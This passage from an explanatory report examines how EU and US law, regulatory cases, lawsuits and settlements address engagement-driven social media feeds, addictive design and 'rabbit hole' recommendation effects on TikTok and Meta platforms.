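The EU's main law on feeds is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and took effect for the first of them in August 2023, according to the law firm Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including serious harm to people's mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. A company that fails to do so faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

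Article 38 requires each of these platforms to offer at least one version of its feed that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like or do. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular in the user's region and around the world. If a user in the EU switches to it, TikTok will no longer show her more war clips because she watched one. But in the week a war breaks out, the most popular videos may well be about the war, so she could still see many of them.

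The DSA doesn't ban engagement-based ranking or define how much distressing content is too much, which Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International considers a serious weakness. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026), she argues that enforcement is slow because regulators start from the companies' own risk reports and must prove, without clear standards to measure against, that they fall short. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

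### Two cases about compulsive use

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has accused TikTok and Meta of "addictive design". The findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission decides.

The TikTok findings came first, on 6 February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations encourage people to keep scrolling on "autopilot". The Commission said that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that people could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically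 false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

On 10 July, the European Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It asked Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Changing the recommender system could affect which posts people see, but the other two changes would only affect how people move from one post to the next. A user who stops scrolling sooner will see fewer alarming posts in total, even if those posts make up the same share of the feed. There is little evidence so far on how much removing infinite scroll would help people.

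*Press-Release Governance* (2026), an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and describes the decision as partly symbolic. The DSA's wording gives this criticism some support, because its operative provisions do not use the term "addictive design". Two newer proposals are the first EU legislative texts to do so, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Under the DSA, the Commission therefore has to argue that such design creates one of the broader risks the law mentions, such as harm to mental well-being.

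Neither case had reached a final decision as of November (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*). DSA proceedings have no fixed deadlines, and the Commission says it would rather fix the problem than impose a fine.

### The case about rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes" in its "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of a type of content the more someone interacts with it, which closely matches the ranking step of the doom spiral. Its examples are videos about sadness, isolation and body image.

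Officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents and data from the company. They argue that a video can be harmless on its own but damaging after hundreds like it. This argument fits the results of the TikTok audits better than a claim that the videos become steadily darker, because it requires only that the feed narrow to similar videos.

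The Commission also found that TikTok's safeguards don't work well. It says that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, that the "not interested" button stops working after a while, and that TikTok's "dispersion" models, which are supposed to break up runs of similar videos, are ineffective.

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok accepts that runs of similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may affect well-being even when every video follows the rules (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). But TikTok gave a single rating to a broad group of risks that also includes dangerous challenges and comparison with other people. That rating was medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after them.

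TikTok based the lower rating partly on the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so removals can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok also doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates. A better measure would be how often users still get a fifth video on the same theme after TikTok has tried to vary their feed.

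The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for, instead of on signals such as viewing time. This would weaken the loop directly, because lingering on a clip would no longer count as a request for more. In Milli's simulation, a feed built from stated preferences contained less anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed. But a user who asks for war news would still get it, and a user who states no preferences would give the system little information on which to base recommendations.

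TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

It is unclear whether the case could extend to frightening news. Ströbele Romero reports that a Commission spokesperson listed anxiety among the possible harms, along with stress, sadness and worsening eating disorders. Officials did not name war, disaster or crime among the subjects of concern. Article 34 covers harm to mental well-being whatever the subject, so the Commission could in principle make the same argument about a feed full of missile strikes. But it would have to defend limits on the spread of accurate news, which is much harder than defending limits on extreme dieting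 videos. A separate Commission inquiry into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open in July.

### Europe's new proposals

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The Act would also set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account. Children aged 13 and 14 could use only "mini accounts" created by their parents and capped at an hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The Act needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

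Article 28 of the DSA already gives minors some protection. In its 2025 guidelines on that article, the Commission suggests that platforms adapt their recommender systems to reduce children's exposure to harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

The other proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, would matter more to an adult like the woman with the phone. Isola expects it to require accessible controls for switching off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The controls would make it easier for her to stop, but wouldn't change how the feed chooses the next clip.

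### New York and California

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both signed in 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for people under 18. Broadly, both laws define a feed as addictive if it selects or orders other users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device, regardless of how compulsive the feed is. A platform needs a parent's consent to show a minor such a feed. Without consent, it can still show posts from accounts the minor follows or results the minor has searched for.

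This would stop feeds from showing someone more war clips because they lingered on one. It wouldn't limit alarming posts themselves, so a 16-year-old who follows a dozen war reporters could still see every clip they post. Both laws also restrict notifications at night, and California's limits addictive feeds to one hour a day by default, a setting parents can change.

New York's law is set to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general, who published a draft in September 2025, completes detailed rules. California's limits at first cover only users the company knows to be minors, but the law as passed requires companies to check ages from 1 January 2027.

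NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged California's law, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand, including the limits on feeds. The court blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because that requirement singled out a particular kind of content. It did not decide that every personalised feed falls outside the right to free speech. Whether a feed expresses a company's own views may depend on how the feed works, so individual companies could still argue that the law violates their rights.

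### A verdict and two settlements

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, challenging the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube has also appealed.

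The threat of many more damages awards can persuade a company to change, even though an award doesn't specify how it must rank posts. In August 2026, less than ten days into another trial, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general from American states and territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

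Meta agreed to set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, block their access from midnight to 6 a.m., silence push notifications while school is in session and offer them a feed that isn't personalised (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). Only a parent can change the time limit. Of these measures, only the non-personalised feed would interrupt the ranking step, and teenagers would have to choose it.

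TikTok settled with Alabama a month later and made similar promises. Both agreements also pay states more if others adopt similar terms. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that Meta will pay an extra $5 billion if the states persuade its competitors to make similar commitments. Alabama gets $116.2 million from TikTok immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Keller found no precedent for Meta's arrangement, which could make one set of design rules standard across the industry even though no legislature or court has examined whether they work.

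The table shows how the main measures would affect a feed:

| Measure | Who it covers | Change to the feed | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 38 | All EU users of the largest platforms | Option to switch off profiling | User choice |
| EU design cases against TikTok and Meta (not final) | EU users | Breaks, limits on infinite scroll, changes to recommendations | Time and compulsion |
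| EU rabbit-hole case against TikTok (not final) | EU users | Recommendations based on stated wishes | Repeated distressing content |
| KIDS Act (proposed) | Children in the EU | No ranking by engagement alone | Compulsion and repeated content |
| New York and California laws | Minors in those states | No feed based on user data without a parent's consent | Compulsion |
| Meta settlement | American users under 18 | Daily limit, night-time block, optional non-personalised feed | Time and compulsion |

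### The case against regulation

In the United States, the main legal objection to regulating feed design is freedom of expression, because the First Amendment protects publishers' choices about what to print and in what order. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's feed as protected expression when the platform curates it under its own content standards. The Court left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave. The feared doom spiral comes from that kind of response, so a law against showing people more of what they linger on may be easier to defend than a law against frightening posts. But real feeds respond to behavior and also apply content standards, since companies rank some posts lower because they disapprove of them.

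A settlement avoids this question because the company agrees to the terms. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers thought the states had won concessions that courts would have struck down in a law. European law gives regulators more room, but Article 34 also requires platforms to consider risks to freedom of expression and the media. For example, a rule that made war footage less visible because it distressed people could benefit a government that was losing the war.

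Critics also argue that the evidence that feeds cause harm is too weak to justify large changes. The experiments partly support this objection, since any reduction in anxiety after six weeks away from Facebook or Instagram was too small to distinguish from chance. The Los Angeles verdict doesn't resolve it, because a civil jury decides whether a company probably harmed one person, which can be true even if the average user comes to no harm. Supporters of regulation can reply that the law often protects a vulnerable minority, and that the DSA requires companies to assess risks before anyone has proved how many people those risks affect.

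Estimates of compulsive use can make the evidence about alarming news look stronger than it is. In November 2026, a commission of the journal The Lancet Psychiatry gave a figure of more than 10 per cent for problematic use of digital technology. Some news reports applied that figure to doomscrolling, a much narrower category. Someone who can't stop playing a game at night could have a serious problem without reading any bad news.

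Some of the remedies could cause harm too. To treat minors differently, a platform has to know which users are minors, and checking ages may mean collecting identity documents or face scans from adults. As a hypothetical example, if software estimated the ages of 100 million adults and mistook 5 per cent of them for minors, five million people would have to prove their age or accept a child's version of the service. Some would refuse because they don't trust the company with their documents, and others wouldn't have any documents.

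Replacing a personalised feed with a chronological one can also expose people to more posts from untrustworthy sources, as it did on Facebook in 2020. A night-time block would stop a 17-year-old from checking local posts about a wildfire at 2 a.m., though emergency alerts would still reach her phone.

Dittmer objects to age limits for a different reason. She thinks governments have turned to bans for teenagers as a quick fix and left platform design unchanged. A ban would do nothing for adults, and teenagers would see the same feed once they were old enough to join.

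### What platform data could reveal

Much of the dispute about cause continues because the companies hold the best data. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU, though companies can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create security risks. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and other platforms were not giving researchers proper access to data, according to Ströbele Romero.

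The most useful records would show what a feed recommended to each person, how long they watched and what it recommended next. Researchers could then measure how much an extra minute spent on war clips changed the next day's recommendations. They could also separate people who saw more war clips because of their own viewing from those who saw more because everyone was shown more. This would let them estimate the effect of the ranking itself, which outsiders have so far had to study with small groups of volunteers or artificial accounts.

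Companies' internal experiments could be even more informative. Martin describes a Bloomberg report that TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A single death can't show what the changes would have done, but if TikTok chose the control group at random, comparing it with everyone else could show whether the changes reduced repetition, and whether people who saw less repetition came back to the app less often.

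Viewing records alone wouldn't show whether anyone became more anxious, so researchers would also have to survey some of the same users, with their consent. They would need to protect the records, because a list of every video someone watched at night can reveal a lot about their health, politics and fears.
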